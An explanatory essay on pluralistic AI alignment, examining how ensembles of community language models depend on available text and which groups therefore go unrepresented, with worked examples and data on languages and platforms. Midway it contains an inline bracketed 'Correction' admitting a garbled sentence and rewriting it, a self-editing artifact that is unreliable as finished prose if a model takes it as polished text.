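# How the availability of training text decides which communities a pluralistic AI system represents

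## Community models and why they depend on collected text

Pluralistic alignment is a field of AI research that deals with questions on which people reasonably disagree. The usual ways of training an AI system reward it for answers that people like on average, which can hide how much groups differ in what they want. Researchers in the field look for systems that reflect these differences. In one design from 2024, several small AI models, each trained on the writing of one community, respond to a question, and a larger model then composes an answer from their responses.

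A pluralistic AI system that uses community models can represent a community only if somebody has collected enough of its writing. Developers can gather a great deal of text from partisan American news outlets and big online forums. They can gather far less from people who are mostly offline, who speak a language with little digital text, or who rarely write in public.

### One question and the comments behind the answer

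Several European countries have had to decide whether to ban clothing that covers the face in public. Portugal's ban came into force on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Portugal's face-covering ban enters into force* (2026), it carries fines of up to 3,000 euros, exempts places of worship, and sets a prison term of up to two years for anyone who coerces another person into covering their face. Local media traced the law to a proposal by the far-right party Chega that explicitly targeted the burqa.

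Suppose a user asks an AI system for the main views on banning full face coverings in public, and the system consults community models before it answers. A model trained on the writing of the ban's supporters might produce something close to the UK Parliament motion *Ban on full face coverings in public spaces* (2025). Its two signatories argue that covering the face undermines open communication and public safety, and that some women may wear the veil under coercion. A model trained on a civil-liberties forum might produce objections to the state deciding what people wear. The women who wear a burqa or niqab have the most direct stake, since they would pay the fines, and they presumably disagree among themselves. If nobody has collected enough of their writing to train a model, the system's larger model will receive comments about these women but none from a model trained on their own words.

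A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. It writes whole passages by repeatedly picking a likely token. Developers first train a model on an enormous mixed body of text, and can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specific set of data. In both rounds, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the words that actually come next in the training text get a higher probability. Fine-tuning a model on the posts of one forum therefore shifts its output toward what people on that forum tend to write. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, reason from this that simply adding text from a population ought to make a model represent that population better.

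A community model is a language model fine-tuned on text from one community, called its community corpus, so that it answers as that community might. The main model is a large general-purpose model, like ChatGPT, that reads the community models' comments and writes the final answer. The main model and its community models together form an ensemble.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, points out that the ensemble design assumes a community model answers as its community would, and calls this assumption strong and difficult to test. Even a large corpus contains only the words of people who post, and they may not be typical of the community.

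### How Modular Pluralism works

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the ensemble that later papers on the subject often discuss. Many of the most popular AI systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot retrain them when they represent a group badly, and retraining a finished model is expensive even for its owner. Feng and colleagues therefore left the main model unchanged and attached small models to it.

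The first step is training. Feng and colleagues take one existing model, c, and a set of community corpora D₁, D₂, … Dₖ. They fine-tune a separate copy of c on each corpus, which they write as

cᵢ = NLL(c | Dᵢ)

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is the sum, over all tokens in the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Training lowers this sum. The default version has six community models, fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets and social media. Each starts as a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, so community model cᵢ differs from the others only because of the text in Dᵢ.

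Each community model then receives the user's query, q, and writes a comment on it, mᵢ = cᵢ(q), of at most 512 tokens, which is a few paragraphs. The main model reads these comments but never the corpora, so a community can contribute to the final answer only through its model's comment.

The main model uses the comments differently for each of three aims. Sorensen and colleagues proposed these aims, and Feng and colleagues built a mode for each.

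**Overton pluralism.** In political science the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt the term. For them an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. In this mode the main model receives the query along with every comment and has to summarize them:

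response = LLM(q | {m₁, …, mₖ})

Here LLM (large language model) refers to the main model. Its instruction is "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." Feng and colleagues give an example about taking down 4chan, an anonymous discussion board with a reputation for harassment. One of the six comments warned that a takedown might backfire by pushing users to more hidden places, and the final answer includes that warning. This is how the mode is meant to work, since only one community model needs to raise a point.

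The main model can also contribute views that no community model supplied. In another example, about putting an injured animal out of its misery, it added that all living creatures may have a right to live. But such views come from whatever the main model absorbed in its general training, and the ensemble was built because models trained this way tend to learn an averaged preference and struggle with diverse ones. A community without its own model therefore still faces the problem the ensemble was meant to solve.

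**Steerable pluralism** applies when a user wants one perspective represented faithfully, such as that of a political party, a culture or a moral philosophy. The main model again receives all the community models' comments, but it is now prompted to select the one that best reflects the perspective the user named. It then uses that comment to answer the query.

Feng and colleagues' prompt has no option for "none of these". If a user asks how a ban on face coverings looks to a woman who wears the niqab, and the six comments come from American news and social media models, the main model will presumably choose the closest one. The user gets an answer labeled as the requested perspective whether or not any of the comments represents it.

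**Distributional pluralism.** The aim is to match how views are distributed in a population. If 40 percent of a country favours a ban, the model should give that answer with a probability of 0.4. For some questions, the true shares are known from polling. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compiles 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two cross-national surveys, with the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. Feng and colleagues use this collection as one of their tests.

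To produce a distribution, the main model answers the query several times over, each time with a single comment in view. Each pass yields a set of probabilities over the answer options, dᵢ = LLM(q | mᵢ). The ensemble then takes a weighted average:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

The weights add up to 1, and each is meant to reflect the size of a community. Feng and colleagues give the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States as an example, but by default they set all the weights equal. With two models for each of three political leanings, every leaning then gets a third of the total weight, whatever its share of the population. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works in and around the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that under equal weights, splitting one perspective into two components can increase its influence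 even if nobody's views have changed.

The formula can give the wrong majority when some communities have no model. Suppose an ensemble has three community models, and the passes with their comments put support for a ban at 70, 50 and 30 percent. If the communities have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the ensemble's estimate is 0.28 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.54, a majority in favour. But suppose those communities make up only nine tenths of the country, and support in the remaining tenth, which has no community model, is 5 percent. True support is then 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 49 percent, which is not a majority.

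The ensemble's estimate is still 54 percent, because its weights have to add up to 1 over the models it has. This amounts to assuming that the missing tenth of the population holds the average view of everybody else. Survey statisticians call the resulting error coverage error, which occurs when part of the population has no chance of entering the sample. It equals the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between the group's views and the average of the rest (here 0.1 × 0.49, or about five percentage points). A small group can therefore be missing from a national estimate without anyone noticing, even when its members hold very different views. Changing the weights is not a principled fix. A developer could shift weight toward the 30 percent community until the total was right, but only by already knowing the true answer, and no set of weights on these three models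 could bring the estimate below 30 percent.

### A place for any community that has a corpus

Nothing in these formulas limits the number of communities or specifies what kind of group counts as one. Feng and colleagues present this flexibility as a main advantage of the design. If a group is not represented, a developer can train another small model and add it to the set without changing the main model. Feng and colleagues expect that any publicly available community model could be added the same way, including models built by others for other purposes.

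Computing power is not much of an obstacle either. By their estimate, six community models of 7 billion parameters each add about 10 percent to the computation of a main model with 405 billion parameters, and a seventh would add less than 2 percent. They used 405 billion, the size of a large openly available model, because the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 was not public.

Without a corpus Dᵢ there is no community model cᵢ, and without that model there is no comment mᵢ for the main model to summarize, select or average on the community's behalf. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation. They reused existing resources and say that "the large-scale collection of community-specific corpora might be challenging". They also warn that an imbalanced or badly designed set of community models might reinforce stereotypes or introduce biases, and they urge efforts to broaden the set.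 "Challenging" seems too mild a word for a group that hardly writes in public, because there may be nothing to collect.

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The word 'challenging' fits a group with a busy forum, where collection is mostly a matter of effort. For a group that hardly writes in public, there may be nothing to collect."]

Wu and Bodhwani describe the same dependence in general terms. They argue that building a system from separate components makes it easier to inspect, but that the problem of coverage then has to be dealt with earlier, because no later weighting can recover a group that is absent from the components. Inspection is easier because anyone can read the list of community models in an ensemble and see who is not on it, which is much harder to do with the training data of a single large model.

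Other designs don't use community corpora. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give many views on its own, and *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) keeps the three modes but replaces the community models with personas written by another language model. Both designs still need evidence of what a group thinks. The first has to get it from its training examples, and the second from the general knowledge of the model that writes the personas.

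All these designs require a choice of whom to represent. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population of a general system like ChatGPT should be, and leave the question open. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the question of whose values a model should follow as important and unaddressed. A polling organization has to choose at the outset because it needs a sampling frame, the list of people or groups from which it draws its sample. The builder of an ensemble can skip that step. *Modular Pluralism* specifies how to use a community's corpus but not which communities should have one. A builder in a hurry will naturally begin with the corpora that already exist, so when nobody chooses which communities to represent, the supply of text determines it.

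## How existing ensembles got their communities

*Modular Pluralism* took its six default corpora from an earlier paper on media bias, which had compiled them from older collections. The people who first gathered this text were studying political language, not deciding whom an AI system should represent. As a result, ensembles represent the groups that those researchers found easiest to study.

### Democrats and Republicans on Twitter

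Community models are slightly older than ensembles. In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one model on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. They hoped people could use the models to explore how the other side sees the world.

Jiang and colleagues started from a feed of 10 percent of all tweets and kept active users whose profiles placed them in the United States, which left 1,074,650 people. Twitter profiles don't list party membership, so they inferred it from which of 930 politicians' accounts each user followed. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democrats and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. They chose different thresholds to give their sample a ratio of Democrats to Republicans similar to Twitter's, which was about 2.65 to 1.

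The rule yielded 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, together about 24 percent of the sample. Jiang and colleagues excluded tweets from the remaining users, who followed politicians from both parties or too few from either. After dropping very short tweets and balancing the two sides, they had 4,759,441 tweets from each party. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on each set.

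To check the results, they used a survey from the American National Election Studies, an academic project that polls US voters. In April 2020, 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 social groups from 0 to 100. For each of these 30 names, both community models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and another program scored every completion as negative, neutral or positive. They predicted that each person or group would be more popular with voters of the party whose model had the higher average score. The predictions were right 97.33 percent of the time over five runs, which works out to 29 of the 30 names in four runs and all 30 in the fifth.

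That result is less impressive than it looks, because Democrats gave the warmer rating to 70 percent of the names, so a program that always answered "Democrats" would score 70 percent. Jiang and colleagues also searched the two sets of tweets for each name and averaged the sentiment of the matching tweets, without using a language model. This method got 28 of 30 names right. Most of the information was evidently already in the tweets and the party labels, and fine-tuning added about one correct answer. About two thirds of the model's completions appeared word for word in the training tweets.

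Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, scored highly with both models, and Jiang and colleagues suspect Twitter's sampling bias. The simple search ranked Yang first among Democrats and third among Republicans, so the enthusiasm came from the tweets, not the training. The survey test could not detect such a bias because it measures only which party is warmer toward each name, and that order can be right even if both models' scores are far too high.

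Jiang and colleagues conclude that their method could work for any group, "given a sufficiently large sample" of what its members post or read. They don't say how large, but their own corpora had about 100 million words per party, and many groups have far less text. The researchers list the restriction to two parties as a limitation and hope that later work will cover other American communities.

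### Six corpora on American politics

*Modular Pluralism* cites the Twitter study as a precedent but takes its default corpora from *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author, Shangbin Feng. Feng, Park and colleagues wanted to know whether partisan text makes a language model partisan, and whether such a model then makes unfair decisions about hate speech and misinformation. They needed text that differed in political leaning without being openly hateful, so they assembled six corpora, with one each for left, center and right from the news and from Reddit.

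The news articles came from *POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool for detecting ideology in text. The researchers chose 11 American outlets by political leaning and popularity, ranging from Daily Kos and the New York Times through the Associated Press to Fox News and Breitbart. They collected articles published between January 2000 and June 2021 from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, two large public archives of web pages, and kept only the roughly 3.69 million about US politics.

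The political labels were also available. AllSides, an American website, rates news outlets as left, center or right. *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles* (2018) used its ratings for 59 US outlets and explains why they appeal to researchers. Readers rate articles without knowing where they appeared, and AllSides adjusts the results to reflect the range of opinion in the United States. AllSides also labels single articles for a search feature that shows readers how different sides cover a topic. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) collected 34,737 of these articles and found that only about 3 percent had a different label from their outlet. An outlet's rating is therefore a decent guide to what it publishes, and researchers can use it to sort millions of articles without reading them. But the ratings describe the American spectrum, so somebody would have to survey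 Portuguese readers before sorting the Portuguese press in the same way.

For Reddit, Feng and colleagues needed to know which subreddits (topic forums with their own members and rules) lean left or right. They used lists of both kinds that Qinlan Shen and Carolyn Rosé had published in 2021, and took the text from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts. They collected between 800,000 and 950,000 posts for each of the three categories, most of them short.

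The word "center" has two meanings in these corpora. The center news outlets write about politics from a position that Americans consider moderate, while the center Reddit corpus comes from subreddits that aren't about politics. A model trained on the Reddit corpus may well give moderate answers to political questions, but it doesn't represent moderates as a group.

Feng and colleagues also ran the text through a hate speech classifier and removed what it flagged. This was a reasonable precaution before training partisan models, but it means the corpora are cleaned-up versions of what these communities write. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that their framing reflects the United States, where they work, and may not apply elsewhere.

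### What the corpora did to the models

Feng and colleagues further trained two models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each corpus. They then gave the resulting models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social score (liberal to conservative) and an economic score (left to right), each between −10 and 10.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift they highlight came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which took its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's average changes, on scales 20 points long, were:

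| Corpora | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit matters more on social questions because its users argue about culture wars, while the news covers more economics. They also found that training RoBERTa for longer and on more text did not push it to the extremes. They list well-known faults in the test, including an unclear scoring method and a focus on Western debates. The test is probably better evidence for the direction of the shifts than for their size.

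The corpora also had some effect on practical tasks. Models trained on left-leaning text were generally better at recognizing hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while models trained on right-leaning text tended to be better at recognizing hate speech against men or white people. The differences were mostly a few percentage points. Left-leaning models were also stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media, and right-leaning models were stricter with misinformation from left-leaning media.

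Feng and colleagues then combined models with different leanings to detect misinformation. The combination reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the true and the false items) of 90.9 percent, against 88.6 percent for the best single model. This "partisan ensemble" did not write answers, but it showed that a set of models with different leanings could be more useful than one.

### From experiment to default

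*Modular Pluralism* adopted all six corpora a year later. Feng and colleagues had treated political slant mainly as a cause of unfairness that they wanted to measure, but in the ensemble it was the perspective each community model was meant to contribute.

The ensemble's community models are new, so the shifts on the political compass do not apply to them. They also got much lighter training, with one pass through the text, while the 2023 experiments allowed up to 20. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, was a twentieth of the earlier one. This presumably leaves the six models closer to their common starting point. That is only a guess, because the two set-ups differ in other ways, but a later experiment on health questions is consistent with it.

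That experiment comes from Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, a collection of more than 18,000 health-related situations and questions on which people disagree, such as refusing a vaccine or donating your only kidney. People with a stake in such questions include patients, relatives, nurses and religious groups, and American political leanings are not an obvious way to divide them. Shetty and colleagues still tested the ensemble mainly with the six political community models from *Modular Pluralism*. In a smaller test, they substituted its models of continental cultures.

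The ensemble did badly. One measure was the share of relevant values, such as autonomy or the duty to protect others, that an answer covered. With ChatGPT as the main model, the ensemble covered 18 percent, compared with 27 percent for ChatGPT alone and 32 percent for ChatGPT when the prompt asked for diverse perspectives. Asking for diverse perspectives led to higher coverage than the ensemble for all eight main models in their standard, aligned versions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the measure favours long answers and the ensemble's were shorter. It also doesn't show that the choice of communities caused the low coverage. Using the cultural models instead improved coverage by less than three percentage points for each of the three main models tested.

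Shetty and colleagues then left out community text and used instructions alone to assign the same underlying model six health-related roles. The comments written in these roles covered 44 percent of the values, compared with 48 percent for the fine-tuned community models. Ten roles covered 49 percent. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of posts and articles therefore gave about four percentage points more coverage than assigning six roles. But this measure only counts which values come up, so it can't show whether conservatives, for example, would recognize the comments as their own view.

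Later systems have moved away from the six communities, but researchers still use them as a baseline. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* ran the original ensemble's code for comparison. It lists the need for extensive fine-tuning and curated datasets as a drawback of community models, and partly for that reason uses generated personas. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also reran the ensemble, and they criticize its fixed set of models for covering too few perspectives. Their system has no communities. It picks values that seem relevant to a question from a list of 31 and pushes a model's internal activity toward each in turn. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) builds its system around cultures and credits *Modular Pluralism* as one of its inspirations.

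Later work has even kept the number six, which originally came from combining three political leanings with two kinds of source. Shetty and colleagues chose six roles to match the six community models, *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* generates six personas for the same reason, and Zheng and colleagues select six values so that their results are comparable. There are good experimental reasons for keeping the number the same, but no one seems to have argued that questions about health call for six perspectives.

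A list of values can also leave people out even when it includes their values, because the system may rarely choose them. Zheng and colleagues deliberately included moral ideas from outside the West, such as ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity. When their system chose six values for open-ended health situations, it included ubuntu less than 1 percent of the time and "harmfulness" 66 percent of the time.

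### Text, a label and a survey

American partisans appear often in this work because three things a builder needs are available for them: plenty of text by or for them, labels that sort the text by community, and surveys for checking whether a model trained on that text answers as the community does.

| Community | Text | Label | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans on Twitter | 4.76 million tweets per party | Politicians each user follows | Ratings by each party's voters |
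| Left, center and right news audiences | Articles from 11 outlets | AllSides ratings | Polls that record party and ideology |
| Left and right Reddit users | About 0.8 and 0.9 million posts | Published subreddit lists | Polls that record party and ideology |
| Users of non-political subreddits | About 0.95 million posts | Absence of politics | None that obviously fits |

The polls in the middle rows are easy to find. A popular test called OpinionQA draws on the American Trends Panel, a long-running survey by the Pew Research Center. Jo counts 1,506 questions in the test, on topics including politics and religion. *Modular Pluralism* uses it to check whether the ensemble can answer as people of a given party, religion, income or other background would. The ensemble's accuracy was 8.9 percent higher than the strongest alternative's on average and 12.8 percent higher for party, the largest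 gain among the eight kinds of background. The gain for party makes sense, since the ensemble's community models learned from partisan text.

Having only two main parties also makes users easier to sort. A user who follows six Democrats and no Republicans probably leans Democratic. In a country with eight parties that form changing coalitions, the same rule would leave many more people unsorted or require many more corpora.

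A group can have only one or two of these things. The users whom Jiang and colleagues left out had written plenty of tweets, but no rule assigned them to a community. A national census may count the speakers of a minority language, which gives them a clear label, but they write almost nothing online. Many countries have survey results but no matching corpus. A builder could use the cross-national polls that Durmus and colleagues compiled to test a model of Portuguese opinion as a whole, but not a model of Portuguese women who wear the niqab, because country totals don't show their answers separately.

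Without a survey, a builder can still train a model and add it to an ensemble, but nobody can tell how well it represents the group. The problem isn't limited to small communities. Jiang and colleagues compared their two models with each party's voters, though only roughly. The main tests in *Modular Pluralism* score the whole ensemble's final answers, which can be good even if a community model represents its own group poorly. So even the models of the best-documented communities went into the ensemble without being checked against those communities' surveys.

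### Is it reasonable to start with what exists?

There is a good case for using existing text. Liu and colleagues point out that surveys are expensive and political text is abundant. Feng and colleagues needed about 48 hours on a computing cluster to train RoBERTa on their corpora and 83 hours for GPT-2. Recruiting people from communities without archives, getting their permission and collecting enough of their writing would surely have taken much longer, and the project might never have started.

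Shared corpora also make results comparable. If Zheng and colleagues had tested their system against an ensemble with different communities, it would be unclear whether the method or the choice of communities explained the difference. The design also allows additions. *Modular Pluralism* separately added a model for Asian culture and one for African culture, and in each case the ensemble's answers moved closer to survey results from countries on that continent. On this view, the six corpora are a demonstration, and it would be unfair to criticize them for being incomplete.

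Default community models persist partly because researchers need to compare their results with those of earlier papers that used the same models. As of October 2026, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, still cites the ensemble and its "politically or culturally distinct corpora" among the technical foundations for plural systems. The news articles in those corpora end in June 2021, so the default models represent communities as they were several years ago. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that such dates matter. When they split their corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the political center.

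The additions also depended on which communities had datasets available. The two cultural models exist because another team had already released CultureBank, a collection of descriptions of cultural norms. CultureBank let the ensemble reach beyond the United States.

Using six American corpora does little harm in a research paper that compares methods, and switching communities for each paper would make the comparison worse. But comparability doesn't justify a company or public body copying the same six models into a product, because its users need the relevant people represented and don't care whether the results match a baseline from 2024.

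The promise that more models can be added later is true, but it helps some groups much more than others. A builder adding American libertarians can draw on active forums, and pollsters already ask Americans about their ideology. To add Portuguese women who wear the niqab, the builder would probably have to collect the text, work out with the women how to define the community, and pay for a survey. Both additions take equally little extra computing, but other people have already done most of the remaining work for the libertarians.

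## The stages at which a community drops out

A builder already has most of what is needed to represent American libertarians, because they pass easily through several stages, any of which can cause a community to drop out. They are online and write in public, in a language that the usual software handles well. They post on platforms where researchers can collect text, in forums that are easy to recognize as theirs. They also write a lot, and enough of it gets past the filters that remove spam and abuse. Most of the rules at these stages are sensible, and the people who made them were rarely trying to decide whom an AI system should represent.

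### Getting online and writing in public

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, are online and 2 billion are offline (ITU 2026). The 2025 edition of this yearly estimate put the number offline at 2.2 billion, which the agency has since revised to 2.1 billion.

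Poorer and more rural populations are much more likely to be offline. In high-income countries 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Worldwide, the figure is 82 percent in cities and 63 percent in rural areas. The gaps are smaller between men (79 percent) and women (74 percent), and between people aged 15 to 24 (86 percent) and everyone else (74 percent). These disadvantages can combine. Only 14 percent of rural residents in low-income countries are online, according to the agency's 2025 estimate, cited in *Translation and data ethics* (Moorkens and Jannet, 2026).

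*Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) describes a similar split within Bangladesh, where 36.5 percent of rural people and 71.4 percent of urban people use the internet. Just over half of the country's households have internet access, but a household with one shared smartphone can count as connected. Only about 9 percent of Bangladeshis personally use a computer. Someone who occasionally borrows a relative's phone may well be counted as an internet user, but probably won't write long forum posts.

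Many people who are online all day don't write in public either. They read and watch without posting, or they write only to people they know. A woman in Portugal who wears the niqab might discuss the ban every evening in a private chat group but avoid public forums, where strangers could harass her. Researchers normally collect only public text, and rightly so, since the members of a private group haven't agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. But as a result, a community with reason to keep to itself will leave a much smaller corpus than one that is comfortable in public, even if both write the same amount.

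### Writing in a language the tools handle

Many training corpora draw on Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied news articles for the default community models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists languages' shares of this archive and their numbers of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column of the table below gives the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Share per 10 million speakers |
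|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 0.44 |
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | about 0.27 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.055 |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37 | 0.053 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.018 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 | 0.017 |

Czech has about 65 times as much web text per speaker as Arabic. Finnish and Thai have equal shares of the archive, although Thai has almost 13 times as many speakers. Hindi has even less text per speaker than Arabic. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages, reports that Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world but makes up only about 0.2 percent of the archive.

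Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers, about 3.5 percent of humanity, and a literary history of more than 1,400 years. According to W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026), fewer than 0.1 percent of websites use it. A month later, W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7 percent, so English sites outnumber Bengali ones by at least about 500 to 1. Roy and Roy give a ratio of 67 to 1 for training text, but only to illustrate scale, since they compare two different collections. The real gap is probably larger, because the Bengali figure of 30 billion tokens comes from a project devoted to Indian languages, while the English figure of 2 trillion comes from one general collection among many.

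Bengali text also takes more computation to process, because the usual methods of splitting text into tokens suit the Latin alphabet. Roy and Roy give the example of "list index out of range", which takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. The ratio depends on the software and the text, but if it held in general, a Bengali community model limited to the 512-token comments of *Modular Pluralism* could express only about as much as an English model could in 200 tokens.

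Some languages are missing partly because software doesn't recognize them. Common Crawl, which runs a web archive, says its language detector can identify 160 languages. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, count 7,613 living languages. A page in one of the others gets either no language label or a wrong one, so a builder who selects pages by language will never see it. To improve this, Common Crawl's Web Languages Project asks speakers of languages other than English to submit the addresses of websites it should visit. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) tests how well detectors work on real web pages in 109 languages.

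Khanna and Li also compare each language's strength offline with its presence online. They call 27 percent of languages "Invisible Giants", which are strong offline and nearly absent online, and describe them as having millions of speakers. Their method doesn't show that these languages are that large, because it counts a language as strong if its score is above the median. Half of all languages pass that test, however few speakers the typical language has. Their example of Javanese is still convincing. It has more than 69 million speakers and very little text on the platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence.

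A language can have little text even when its speakers write a lot, because they may write in another language. Burkert and colleagues point out that Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but the Philippine internet is largely in English. Many Filipinos' opinions may therefore already be in English corpora, with nothing to mark them as Filipino.

The text available in a community's language may come partly from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports the state media share of FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web pages, as 0.2 percent for Chinese and 17.8 percent for Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in China. More than half of the Uyghur share comes from government-controlled outlets. A builder looking for Uyghur text would find some, but a model trained on it would partly repeat what governments publish in Uyghur.

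Researchers have practical reasons to stay with well-covered languages. They can read the text and check the results, and their models work better in those languages. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English passages into 29 other languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Newer models are narrowing the gap between well-covered languages and the rest. The project deliberately included small languages such as Fijian and Dzongkha, but it left out languages without a settled written standard, which its linguists needed in order to agree on what counts as an error. Kurdish was excluded because it has two competing standards and two writing systems.

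### Platforms that researchers can collect from

In 2023, it became much harder to collect data from the two platforms behind most existing community models. In February, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, the interface through which outside programs request data, and it introduced new paid plans at the end of March. In May, Reddit cut off Pushshift, the archive that had supplied the Reddit posts for the default community models, and in July it began charging heavy users of its own API. Reddit's new terms gave developers no right to train AI models on users' posts without permission. In June 2025, X (formerly Twitter) banned developers from training large AI models on its posts.

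The companies wanted to be paid for valuable data, and many users presumably don't want strangers to train models on their posts. But the change favours communities that already have a corpus. Jiang and colleagues had their tweets, and Feng and colleagues their Reddit posts, before the rules changed. Anyone adding a new community today faces stricter terms and probably greater cost, while the old partisan corpora can still be used by anyone.

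Researchers can still collect from Reddit on a smaller scale. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that uses Reddit's official interface and slows down when it reaches the request limit. It collected 152,761 posts and about 16 million comments from 112 subreddits, dating from January 2022 to April 2026. The software retrieves posts that are new, currently popular, or among the most upvoted of the past year, so older posts with few upvotes are less likely to enter the corpus. Views that are unpopular within a community may therefore be underrepresented even when the community itself is included.

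Researchers also depend on Reddit because it is open. A community that meets in closed Facebook groups or on a messaging service has no equivalent archive, however active its discussions are. Some communities don't want their text collected even when it could be. Moorkens and Jannet, for example, describe Māori groups that claim collective control over data in their language.

### Being active enough

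Researchers then set minimum levels of activity, because they can't learn much about a forum from a handful of posts. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) describes such rules unusually clearly. The study tested whether language models can predict how online communities react to news, so it needed real reactions for comparison. The models often couldn't predict reactions to individual events.

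The study started with all Reddit posts from 2020 that contained "coronavirus" or "covid". It kept only English text, so that differences between languages would not affect the results, and only posts that linked to a news article and had at least ten comments. It then took up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post and treated them as the community's reaction. This left posts from 4,206 subreddits.

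Two more rules reduced these to 207. A subreddit had to have at least two posts about COVID-19 a month for nine or more months, which 256 did. Wen and colleagues also ranked all the subreddits by how many shared news articles they had reacted to, and a subreddit had to be in the top 300. The remaining steps made the collection smaller without removing any more communities.

| After this step | Subreddits | Posts | Reactions |
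|---|---|---|---|
| English, news link, ten comments | 4,206 | 141,487 | 651,433 |
| Monthly posts and shared news | 207 | 117,478 | 546,357 |
| Choice of news topics | 207 | 67,654 | 315,977 |
| At most one random post per subreddit per month | 207 | 2,194 | 9,947 |

The two rules removed 95 percent of the subreddits but only 17 percent of the posts. The subreddits that were kept had about 568 posts each on average, and the removed ones had 6. Anyone checking only how much text the rules removed would have seen little reason to worry.

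Dropping a forum with six relevant posts in a year is hard to object to. Requiring shared news is more debatable. Wen and colleagues wanted communities reacting to broadly the same events, which makes comparison fairer. But a forum for one small town, or for immigrants who mostly read newspapers from their home country, could be very active and still rank low. At least 49 subreddits met the activity rule and were excluded only because of the ranking.

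The choice of topics works in a similar way. Wen and colleagues scored each key phrase in the news articles by

score = log(1 + n) × c/207

where n is how often the phrase occurs in total and c is the number of subreddits in which it appears. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times in a single subreddit scores log(1,001) × 1/207. A phrase that occurs just once in each of the 207 subreddits scores log(208) × 1, which is about 160 times higher. They kept 272 high-scoring phrases and discarded posts whose articles contained none of them. All 207 communities remain after this step, but mostly with their reactions to news that interested everybody. A subject that mattered intensely to one of them would have been unlikely to make the list.

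These rules produced a test, so no one can use it to check a model of a subreddit that fails them. RedditPersona applies similar rules to training. Its users supply a list of subreddits, and the software removes those that are private, are marked as unsuitable for work, or have few subscribers. For their own trial, Ghaffari and colleagues chose subreddits related to well-being in cities. They kept people who had written at least ten comments across at least two of the subreddits, which left 301,429 people.

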